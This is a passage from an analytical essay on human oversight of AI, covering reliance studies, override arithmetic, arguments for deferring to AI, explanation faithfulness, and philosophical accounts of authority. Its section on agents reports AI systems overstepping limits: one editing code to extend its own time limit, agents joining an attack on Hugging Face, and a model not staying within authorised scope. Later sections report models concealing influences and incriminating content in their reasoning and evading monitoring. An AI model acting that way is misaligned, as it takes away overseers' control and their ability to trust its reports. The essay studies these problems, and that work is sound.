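Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these results make people look worse than they are. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 questions, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than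 the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17). The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers.

Neither figure differs clearly from zero, and no experiment in the collection compared participants who received feedback with participants who did not. Still, it would be rash to judge experienced overseers by people who have spent half an hour on an unfamiliar task. Much depends on whether the real job provides feedback. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy that she was right to overrule the software. A bank employee who turns down a loan the software recommended never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

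### Office workers and overseers of agents

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how much to check. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week and gave 936 examples of using it in their jobs. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), a news article on the survey, workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, and workers with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into the work and steering the task.

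The survey relied on people's memories of their own effort and did not check whether their work was correct. It also does not establish causation. Confidence in the AI may make workers careless, but they may also be confident because the AI has worked well for them on easy tasks that need little checking. If so, some of the reported decline in critical thinking reflects appropriate reliance.

Fieldwork shows in more detail what an overseer has to notice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. Its final figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass, but when the team checked its method, they found that it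 had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to match the average of the others.

Someone who checked only the output would have accepted this result, and most experiments on reliance would have scored that decision as correct. Another error in the same laboratory was even harder to see. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the graph looks reasonable.

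Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Having an agent ask permission at every step isn't a solution either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this impossible by construction in a long task, and warns that reviewers with too much to approve start to rubber-stamp.

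Better agents may be harder to supervise. Passi and Singh argue that people grow complacent with an agent that is usually right and find its rare failures harder to notice. In 1983, Bainbridge made a similar point about the skills of plant operators. Passi and Singh conclude that an overseer can step in effectively only with enough knowledge of the system, a usable view of what it is doing and real control over it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a similar list but adds that the overseer must control her own actions and have intentions that fit the role.

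The laboratory cases show how errors stay hidden, but not how often people miss them. The scientists involved were testing agents and had time to investigate. An employee supervising agents on live work, with a deadline, would probably catch fewer errors.

### Himmelreich's argument for deferring to AI

Himmelreich (2026), in a February talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*, draws a radical conclusion from this kind of failure. He starts from the premise that human oversight requires people who are good at overseeing AI. He argues that people who get advice from an AI are bad overseers because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the advice less when it would help them most.

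Himmelreich recommends that decision-makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. If they don't, third parties may make the commitment for them. Himmelreich limits the claim to some situations and to human-in-the-loop oversight.

The talk's abstract cites no experiments, but some published results fit its central premise. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) refers to work suggesting that how much people rely on AI depends more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. If so, a person who is wrongly sure about a case will tend to ignore good advice about it. The losses in Vaccaro's collection where the AI was stronger also fit the premise, but they would look the same if people rejected advice more or less at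 random, so they don't show that people misjudge which cases are hard.

One experiment gives slight evidence against this. In *Guided By AI* (2024), participants exploring data with an AI used 57% of its suggestions in the hard version of the task and 50% in the easy version. But they probably knew that the hard version was hard, and Himmelreich is concerned with hard cases that look easy. The AI was also less accurate in the hard version. This result is more useful, because deferring on hard cases helps only if the AI handles them better than the person does, and both may misread a blurred scan.

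Others accept that people have a poor record as overseers without giving up on human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points out that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, describes human oversight as necessary but at risk of becoming an illusion of control unless the conditions it needs are made explicit. Employers can change incentives and training, but if people can't tell which cases are hard for them, that is more difficult to fix. This is why so much of Himmelreich's argument depends on that premise.

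The comparison with Odysseus also has limits. He knew where the Sirens were and how long the danger would last, and he trusted his crew to hold the course. A doctor who commits to following software on every chest X-ray has to follow it even on images unlike any that its makers tested. Odysseus also chose to be tied up, and even if the software is more accurate than doctors, that may not give anyone else the right to make them follow it.

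### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer who sees every answer overrides 40% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, each override turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900) | 765 stay right | 135 spoiled |
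| AI wrong (100) | 60 stay wrong | 40 repaired |

After her review, 805 answers are right, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80.5%. She has some skill, since she is more than two and a half times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers are nine times as common, so she overrides more right answers than wrong ones.

The general condition is easy to derive. Let a be the AI's accuracy, w the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and r the share of its right answers that she overrides. Accuracy after the review is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w. This is higher than a only if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, if (1 − a)w is greater than ar. Dividing both sides by r and by (1 − a) gives the condition:

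w/r > a/(1 − a)

A reviewer improves an AI's accuracy only if the share of errors she corrects, divided by the share of right answers she spoils, exceeds the AI's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 15% of right answers has a ratio of about 2.7, so she would improve only an AI that is right less than about 73% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio is 9. In 1,000 of that AI's answers, she would correct 40 of the 100 errors and spoil 135 of the 900 right answers. Even if she corrected all 100 errors, she would still make the results worse. If she still corrected only 40, she would have to spoil fewer than 40 right answers to improve them. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is 99.

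In the usual terms, this reviewer's rate of over-reliance is 60% and her rate of under-reliance is 15%. Only under-reliance can bring accuracy below 90%, the level it would stay at if she accepted everything. Experiments on over-reliance therefore show that a reviewer may add little, but a case for removing her on grounds of accuracy needs evidence of under-reliance. If she commits to deferring to the machine, she will stop rejecting its correct answers but will also accept all its errors.

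The same arithmetic applies to the bird pictures. The AI alone was wrong on 27% of them, and people using it scored 17 percentage points higher than it did alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also changed any correct answers to wrong ones. So people can oversee a machine well, at least when they are better at the subject than the machine is.

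*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, by Langer, Baum and Schlicker, proposes using signal detection theory to study questions such as whether the reviewer in the example could do better by overriding less often. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong answers from right ones, from her response bias, which is how readily she objects. Telling the reviewer to override less often would change only her bias. In the standard version of the model, if wrong overrides and missed errors count as equally bad, a reviewer of her sensitivity would do best to override about one answer in 700, and would gain practically nothing. To be useful, she would have to get better at recognising errors.

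### Rare and severe errors

So far, every mistake has counted as equally harmful. Now suppose that each of the 40 errors she catches would have done 20 times as much harm as any other mistake. Without her, the total harm is 40 × 20 + 60, or 860. With her, it is 60 + 135, or 195. Accuracy still falls to 80.5%, but the review is now well worth having. It would reduce total harm even if the errors she catches were only 3.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduces, since she spoils 135 answers and repairs 40.

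If k is that ratio, the condition becomes k × w/r > a/(1 − a). Accuracy alone can therefore be a poor guide. Missing a third of the abnormal images in the Indian dataset lowered the chest X-ray software's accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because nearly all the images were normal.

High stakes alone do not show that a person should review every decision. Review came out ahead in the previous example because the errors people caught were the most harmful ones. Suppose instead that only five of the AI's 100 errors are severe, that a severe error does 20 units of harm and an ordinary one does 1, and that the reviewer catches both kinds equally often. She then repairs two severe errors and 38 ordinary ones, which prevents 78 units of harm, but the answers she spoils cause 135. If all five severe errors were among the 40 she caught, she would prevent only as much harm as she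 caused. Her own mistakes may also be severe, for instance if she dismisses a correct warning of bleeding in the brain.

Some severe errors, such as a dose ten times too high, are easy to see, but others look like ordinary results, as the shifted video labels did. An article published by the Modern War Institute argues that human oversight can work as a backstop when stakes are low, because errors are visible and people can revisit decisions, but works less well in a crisis, when people must decide quickly on incomplete information. Catching an error matters more when stakes are high, but high stakes often come with conditions that make people catch fewer errors.

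We can learn little from experiments about how well people catch very rare errors. In the maze study, the AI was wrong on one question in five. Watching for one disaster in ten thousand cases is a different task, and a person's attention probably fades long before the disaster comes.

### Shared errors and disputes about values

The calculation also treats each case separately, so it leaves out the risk of many cases going wrong together. Radiologists at a hundred hospitals will make different mistakes, but if all the hospitals use the same software, one fault may affect every patient with a certain condition in all of them. Two arrangements with the same average accuracy can therefore carry very different risks. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that when many organisations use the same AI systems, shared weaknesses can turn local failures into widespread ones.

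An override can then also reveal a fault that affects everyone, a benefit the figures above leave out. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing the fault, and they judge independently, the chance that ten of them all miss it is about 0.6%. A single report might lead the manufacturer to correct the software everywhere, but only if someone collects the reports and takes them seriously. People's judgments also won't always be independent of one another or of the machine's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Still, a regulator who made every hospital defer to the machine would lose this source of warnings altogether.

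The calculation can't begin when a decision has no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments. If a city council uses AI to rank families for social housing, an official might move a family with a sick child ahead of one that has waited longer. Whether this improves the ranking depends on how much illness should count relative to waiting time. The developer could compare the AI's rankings with past decisions, but that would treat the values of earlier officials as correct.

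Values also enter decisions that look purely technical. Someone has to decide how many needless brain scans are as bad as one missed bleed, as someone did in choosing the number 20 in the example above. An AI may predict bleeding better than any doctor and still have no special claim to set that number. Himmelreich's argument is therefore strongest where people agree on the goal, can check the answers later, and know that the AI does better than the people who would review it.

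### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI adviser can be wrong, but it leaves the action to someone else, whereas an agent can also do things that nobody allowed. Passi and Singh cite a test of the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

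Much more capable agents have shown the same kind of behaviour in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that during a security evaluation in July, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

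An agent may reach a correct result by forbidden means, so accuracy is the wrong measure for such behaviour. A person who had promised to defer to the agent would have given up the power to refuse. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents went wrong together, also shows what shared errors can look like.

These cases do not show that having a person approve each step works, though. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the model before release, and it traced the July attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Human oversight mattered in these cases because people could investigate, stop the agents and cancel a release. Himmelreich's claim about humans in the loop does not apply to those powers, so an argument for giving them up would need different premises.

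### Deferring to an AI and being supervised by one

Deferring to an AI means acting on its answer, while letting it supervise people gives it power over decisions they still make. A doctor can follow software whenever it reports bleeding in the brain without letting it block her prescriptions. A fighter pilot can accept a system that pulls the jet out of a dive without deferring to it about where to fly. Even if Himmelreich is right, his argument supports only the claim that people should defer to AI.

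There is much less evidence on how well machines review people than on how well people review machines. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed.

The same condition for useful overrides applies when machines override people. If a doctor's decisions are right 99% of the time, a machine that overrides her improves accuracy only if it is more than 99 times as likely to step in when she is wrong as when she is right. Auto GCAS is designed to be selective in this way, but few mistakes in a hospital or an office are as easy to detect as a jet about to hit the ground.

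A machine that is more accurate than the doctor and sees the same evidence could meet the condition by overriding her whenever they disagree. But then her decisions would no longer affect the outcome, and the hospital would have automated her job. For the pair to do better than the machine alone, the machine would have to identify the cases where she is right and it is wrong. Many people in the experiments lacked this ability when the AI was more accurate than they were.

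There are reasons to doubt that current AI systems can supervise people well. Ibrahim and colleagues describe language models as unable to express uncertainty reliably and inclined to agree with their users. A supervisor with these habits might defer to a confident surgeon who is wrong. Luna, the AI shop manager, changed its recommendation from a written warning to dismissal after one leading question. An AI supervisor may also have less information than the person it supervises. For example, it may have only the patient's record, while the doctor has examined the patient.

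Software can check every case the same way at the end of a night shift, when a human supervisor would be tired, and it can compare thousands of decisions that no single person would see together. How much these advantages matter varies by job. Before letting a machine override its doctors, a hospital would need to know how often the machine catches their errors and how often it blocks correct decisions. The machine's score on a medical test doesn't measure either.

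## Whether being able to explain itself qualifies a system to supervise

A doctor needs an explanation to know why a machine has flagged her prescription, even if she knows how often it catches doctors' errors. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for its decisions in terms that the people concerned can understand, and one argument for machine oversight depends on it. According to this argument, people have to check AI systems because nobody can see how the systems reach their decisions, and people check them badly. It concludes that a system that gave its reasons would need less checking, and could instead check people by explaining to them why their decisions looked wrong.

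Even writers who expect a great deal from explanation tend not to conclude that an AI system's ability to explain itself qualifies it to supervise people.

### What advocates of explanation claim

In *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, Michael (2021) comes close to saying that a system that can explain itself is qualified to supervise. He compares the history of AI to that of industry. Deep learning, in which a program learns which features of the data matter, reduced people to labelling data for machines, much as the assembly line had reduced them to performing the steps a machine could not. In the revolution he expects next, machines will act autonomously, while people guide, evaluate and monitor them by exchanging explanations with them. For example, a user can tell a call-handling assistant that it should have blocked a call because she was in a meeting, and the assistant can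 apply that reason to later meetings. Michael hopes such machines will be "transparent and sociable coworkers", but he does not put them in charge of anyone.

Two of his remarks do favour machine oversight, though. He holds that how well the person and the machine perform together matters more than which of them decides. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to object if the pair does best when the machine checks the person. He also observes that a machine influences people even when it only proposes options. In his example, software offers a civil servant three schedules for collecting a neighbourhood's rubbish, with an argument for each. If it left one out, or argued for it weakly, she might never consider it.

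*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of combining people with AI. In the simplest, a person accepts or rejects each of the machine's predictions. In another, a separate program assigns each case to either the person or the machine. In the most integrated, the person and the machine show each other their reasoning and correct it until they reach an answer. A program that decides which cases a person may handle, or that corrects her reasoning, already supervises her a little, yet Punzi and colleagues present these designs as ways of giving people more control over AI.

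Others say more bluntly that the aim is to keep people in charge. The Washington Times (2018) introduced a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the promise that "humans always stay at the helm". Several definitions collected in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) describe explanations as a way to help people notice when an AI's recommendation may be wrong. These sources present explanation as a way to repair human oversight. Using it to justify machine oversight reverses that purpose and needs a separate argument.

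### What an explanation is for

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Which answer is useful depends on what someone wants to do with it.

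If the supervised person wants to learn from the system's explanation, it has to suit her. Michael points out that "milk is a dairy product" and "milk contains lactose" are both good reasons to avoid milk, but the first is useful to a vegan and the second to someone who can't digest lactose. Similarly, a radiologist will learn more from "there is a shadow behind the heart" than from a list of pixel values.

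A worker may also want to contest the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that American judges have to explain criminal sentences so that defendants can detect and challenge mistakes. People can sometimes contest a decision without an explanation if they can compare it with a fixed rule. A driver can dispute a speed warning by pointing to the road sign, but a worker whom software has rated as unproductive has no basis for disputing the rating until she knows what the software counted.

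A court or regulator may want the explanation to hold someone to account. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that when lawyers ask why something happened, they want to know whether the people involved acted as they should have. A wrong diagnosis does not prove that a doctor was negligent, so a court asks what information she considered and how she reasoned from it. Courts have long-established standards for judging her answer but few for judging a machine's. Reed and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla's driving software apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. No human driver ought to make that mistake. Yet until then, by their account, the cars had had far fewer accidents than human drivers would have had. Even a perfect explanation of the crash would not settle whether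 to judge the software by that mistake or by its overall accident record.

### Why explaining is not enough

An explanation can also show that a system is unfit to supervise anyone. Michael imagines a self-driving car that swerves and narrowly misses a cyclist. The passengers assume it swerved to avoid him, but the car explains that it swerved to mark exactly one year since its manufacture. The explanation is clear and, in the story, true, but it gives the passengers a strong reason to stop using the car. A supervisor therefore needs good reasons as well as the ability to state them, and someone has to be able to tell whether they are good.

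A system doesn't always need to explain itself to supervise people. The F-16's collision-avoidance system helps an unconscious pilot without giving him reasons. Juries in the United States don't have to explain their verdicts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe two other ways to hold an AI system accountable: statistics on its performance and, in rare cases, mathematical proof that it follows a certain procedure. But statistics cannot show whether the system was right about a particular patient or defendant. Explanation therefore matters most when a single decision seriously affects someone and there is time to argue about it.

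Good reasons do not by themselves give anyone power over a decision. A defence lawyer may explain perfectly why a sentence is too harsh, and the judge is still free to impose it. Whether anything else could entitle a machine to more power than the lawyer has is a question about authority. An explanation can help people find mistakes, their own or the machine's, if it is true and they know how to use it.

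### Experiments with explanations

*Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments with professionals, cites earlier studies in which explanations improved people's work with AI, some in which they made almost no difference, and some in which they made it worse. Explanations can overload people with information or lead them to look only for what confirms their view.

In the first of its own experiments, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments in large cities. For each apartment, they chose whether to predict the price themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Before they began, some agents saw charts of how the AI generally used an apartment's features to predict its price. The others saw no explanation.

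| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' overestimate of their own success rate | 43.3 percentage points | 29.3 percentage points |
| Share of predictions handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of agents and AI together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanations made the agents more modest but did not significantly raise their own success rate. When the agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an apartment's details, the explanations did not improve the predictions they then made themselves, which suggests that they had learned nothing new about prices. They had instead become better at recognising which apartments to leave to the AI. Even so, the AI alone would have had an average error of only €113,524.

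This result bears on Himmelreich's argument, which depends on people mistaking hard cases for easy ones. If an explanation can partly correct that mistake, people have less need to promise in advance that they will always defer. But the agents became less confident in a setting where the AI was much better than they were. In the second experiment, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, and the effect arose mainly when they saw that the AI's logic differed from their own. Bad logic would also differ from a competent person's, so an AI that used it might make her doubt herself for no good reason.

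The experiments also don't show whether explanations help people spot wrong advice, since participants saw no advice before they decided. They chose whom to trust with a task, while a supervised doctor has already made a decision and has to judge an objection to it. Explanations might help her more if she also found out afterwards who had been right, and the figures from Berger and colleagues are tentative evidence for this.

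### Why a convincing explanation proves little

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that a doctor who finds the machine's objection convincing should not take that as a sign that it is sound. In one experiment, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a big international contest. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

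The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Participants could also hardly tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

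The participants were not experts defending decisions in their own field, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A doctor is harder to fool about medicine than a member of the public is about housing policy. In the study, the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But the case for machine oversight assumes that the machine's knowledge is better than that of the person it supervises, who may therefore be unable to check some of its claims. Most of the effect on opinions had also worn off five to ten months later, but that would not help a doctor who changes a prescription immediately.

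The finding about quantity suggests limiting an AI supervisor to one or two claims that the person can check against the file, instead of letting it make a long, fluent argument. This would remove the AI's main advantage in persuasion, although a short false claim can still convince people.

### Whether AI systems give their real reasons

An explanation can be plausible without describing what actually produced the decision. If Michael's car had swerved because it was the car's birthday but told the passengers it was avoiding the cyclist, they would have found the explanation convincing and learned nothing about what the car would do next.

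Some methods of explaining AI are prone to this problem. In one that Michael describes, engineers take a system whose workings nobody can follow, train a simpler model to imitate it, and use the simpler model to provide explanations. Michael objects that this does not reveal how the original system reached its prediction, and he prefers systems whose own workings people can follow. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are less concerned, because they think the law requires an explanation of how certain factors affected the outcome, which investigators can work out from the outside by changing the inputs.

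Their test treats the explanation as a rule that makes predictions of its own. Let f(x) be the system's decision in case x, and e(x) the decision that would follow if the explanation were the whole truth. The explanation is faithful around x if

e(x′) = f(x′)

for x itself and for every case x′ that differs from it only slightly. For example, if a bank's software gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, it should approve a similar applicant whose income is high enough. If it still refuses, the explanation was unfaithful. Because investigators can repeat this for many cases, they can also measure how often a system's explanations are faithful.

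Language models can explain themselves, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to exam questions and looked at cases where a cue influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training. Even so, about four in ten of DeepSeek-R1's explanations omitted a factor that had influenced the answer.

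A model's omissions may also follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. So a correct answer may come with impressive reasoning that doesn't mention how much a hint contributed. Even without planted hints, models sometimes give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Models trained to reason did this less, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

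Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are not clearly better in this respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra better behaved overall, but it still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Astra also uses a technique called looped Transformers, and some safety experts fear that other companies will take it further, until people cannot read the models' reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). If that happened, explanations would become less trustworthy just as the systems became capable enough for people to want them as supervisors.

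### Do people explain themselves any better?

One reply is that people invent explanations too. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite a 1977 article by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Reed and colleagues make a similar point about the stories people tell in court. A head surgeon who overrules a junior colleague may sincerely cite the patient's blood pressure when a bad experience last week actually influenced her. Hospitals let her supervise anyway, so it looks like a double standard to reject a machine as a supervisor because its explanations are sometimes unfaithful.

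The reply works against anyone who would reject machines on that ground alone. An invented reason can also be worth heeding. If the patient's blood pressure really is too low for the operation, the junior surgeon should take notice, whatever made his superior mention it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for the time being, the law ask about as much of AI systems as of people. They thought AI would have an advantage, because a system can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly and isn't subject to social pressure. Later results with language models make this look too hopeful, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and then even a perfect record of that reasoning is little help.

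There are also good reasons to test machines more strictly than people. People are fairly good at guessing each other's hidden motives. The junior surgeon may suspect that his superior is tired, vain or still upset about last week, because he knows these states from his own experience. Hardly anyone would guess that a car had mistaken another vehicle for the sky, so an unfaithful explanation from a machine may be harder to detect than one from a person. The same software may also supervise thousands of people, so a hidden flaw in its reasons can do more damage than one surgeon's bad experience.

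A third is that machines are easier to test. An engineer can quickly rerun software on the same case with one fact changed and no memory of the first run, which nobody can do with a surgeon. It is reasonable to require machines to take this test even though no human could. But the ease of testing could also favour machine oversight. If a system passed such tests repeatedly, its supervisors would have better evidence about its reasons than they have ever had about a surgeon's.

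### A judge and a sentencing alert

Suppose a judge plans to sentence a burglar to 36 months in prison. Her court uses software that estimates the usual sentence from past cases and raises an alert when hers differs by more than six months, much like the platform in Jiangsu. This software also gives a reason. Her screen shows an estimate of 24 months, with the explanation that the defendant wrote the victim a letter of apology and that similar defendants who apologised received about two years.

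The message is faithful if the letter really did lower the estimate. It is merely plausible if the letter, though real, had no effect and the software lowered the estimate because of the defendant's address in a wealthy district. Judges in the past were more lenient towards people from there. The judge sees the same words either way, and only running the software again with one fact changed would reveal the difference.

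| File given to the software | If the letter lowered the estimate | If the address lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months, alert | 24 months, alert |
| Without the letter | 35 months, no alert | 24 months, alert |
| With an address in a poorer district | 24 months, alert | 35 months, no alert |

If the message is faithful, the judge can use it. She may realise that she overlooked the letter and tends to give apologies too little weight. Or she may decide the letter is insincere, in which case the alert gives her no reason to change the sentence. The prosecutor can contest the alert by showing that the defendant copied the letter from a website. An appeal court reviewing the sentence can ask whether an apology should be worth a year in prison, which is a proper question for a court.

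If the message is merely plausible, all of these people waste their effort on the letter. Suppose the judge accepts the reason and reduces the sentence to 24 months. That may be fair to this defendant, if his apology deserves a year. But when the next burglar, from a poorer district, writes an equally good letter, the software raises no alert. Without the reminder, the judge gives him 36 months. The two burglars get different sentences because of where they live, though both sets of written reasons look lawful. If the judge instead rejects the first letter, she has answered an argument that had nothing to do with the alert. She still doesn't know that the software favours people from wealthy districts, so she can't warn anyone.

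A judge with a full list of cases can't rerun the software for each one. The court could let the prosecution and the defence do it, since each has a reason to look for flaws, and an outside auditor could test a sample of cases. They would need to check whether the software indirectly uses facts left out of the file. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that software can reconstruct sensitive facts from other data, so an address could stand in for a defendant's wealth. To detect this, the court would have to record defendants' wealth and use it only for testing.

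Even when the software gives a faithful reason for its estimate, the estimate may influence the judge more than the reason does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read pretrial case files, some with a risk score calculated by software. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, but they tended to stay close to it, and under some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. A court could reduce this risk by having the software mention the letter without estimating a sentence. The judge could still notice what she had missed, and would have to decide for herself how much it mattered.

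## Whether better judgment gives a right to supervise

Suppose the sentencing software always gave its real reasons and proposed better sentences than the judge. She would be unwise to ignore it, but it doesn't follow that she has a duty to obey it, or that her court may let it change her sentences. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* draws this distinction for states. A state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands, and it has authority if its commands create duties. The system that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive commands nobody, so it needs only the first kind of justification. A machine that gives a doctor orders also needs the second if she would be wrong to disobey.

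The evidence that machines judge better than humans is mixed, and philosophers disagree about how much supervision better judgment would justify.

### Raz on authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how good judgment can create authority. On his view, someone normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating their directives as binding than by deciding for herself what to do. The exception is any matter where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), an article on law-making and generative AI, reads Raz as giving one structure for every kind of authority, from parents to governments. If that is right, his account should also apply to machines.

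TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, shows why it can be better to treat a directive as binding than as advice. When two aircraft come too close, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it told a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, while the other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it, unless that would endanger the aircraft.

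TCAS meets Raz's main condition because pilots already have a reason to avoid a collision, and they have only seconds to act. A crew that weighs the instruction against its own view may choose the same direction as the other aircraft, so even a crew with excellent judgment does better by obeying. The exception doesn't apply, since hardly anyone thinks that choosing between climbing and descending is an important part of running one's own life. But the authority this gives TCAS is narrow, lasting less than a minute and covering only whether the aircraft goes up or down.

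Suppose an AI system assigned school-leavers to careers, and ten years later 80% were content with their work, compared with 60% of those who chose for themselves. The system would seem to meet the main condition, because people have good reason to want work that suits them. Most of us would still say it has no right to assign anyone a career, because choosing one's work is a large part of leading one's own life. The system could instead advise people and leave the choice to them.

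Raz's exception explains this verdict, but accepting it means that 20 more people in every 100 end up in work they dislike. His formula also doesn't specify which decisions are more important to make for oneself than to make well, or how much worse the results may get before that changes. Someone who sees a job only as a source of income might reasonably let the system choose. The figures may also overstate the system's advantage, since a musician who would have been more content as an accountant may have cared more about something other than contentment.

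On Raz's account, authority also varies from person to person. Prescribing software might have authority over a junior doctor but none over a specialist who knows more than it does, so a hospital that made everyone obey it would be going too far. *Authority and Expertise* adds two limits. An expert's directives don't help someone who finds interpreting them as hard as assessing the reasons herself. And people in a society who hold different values may have reason to obey different experts, or none, so no expert has authority over everyone. A machine might get round the second limit by giving each person directives that suit her own values. That would work for diets but not for tax rates, which have to be the same for people who disagree about them.

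### Estlund's objection that experts are not bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that better judgment is enough even where everyone must live under one decision. The argument he opposes goes back to Plato, and Danaher sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
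3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.
4. So those who know best should rule.

The argument is no stronger or weaker when applied to machines instead of people. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know more about them. But he denies that knowing more entitles those people to power, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006).

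Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if all reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Economists may well understand tariffs better than other voters, but a reasonable citizen could suspect that economists share a bias that outweighs their knowledge. For Estlund, that possibility is enough to defeat their claim to rule. Citizens could have the same suspicion about an AI system and the company that trained it.

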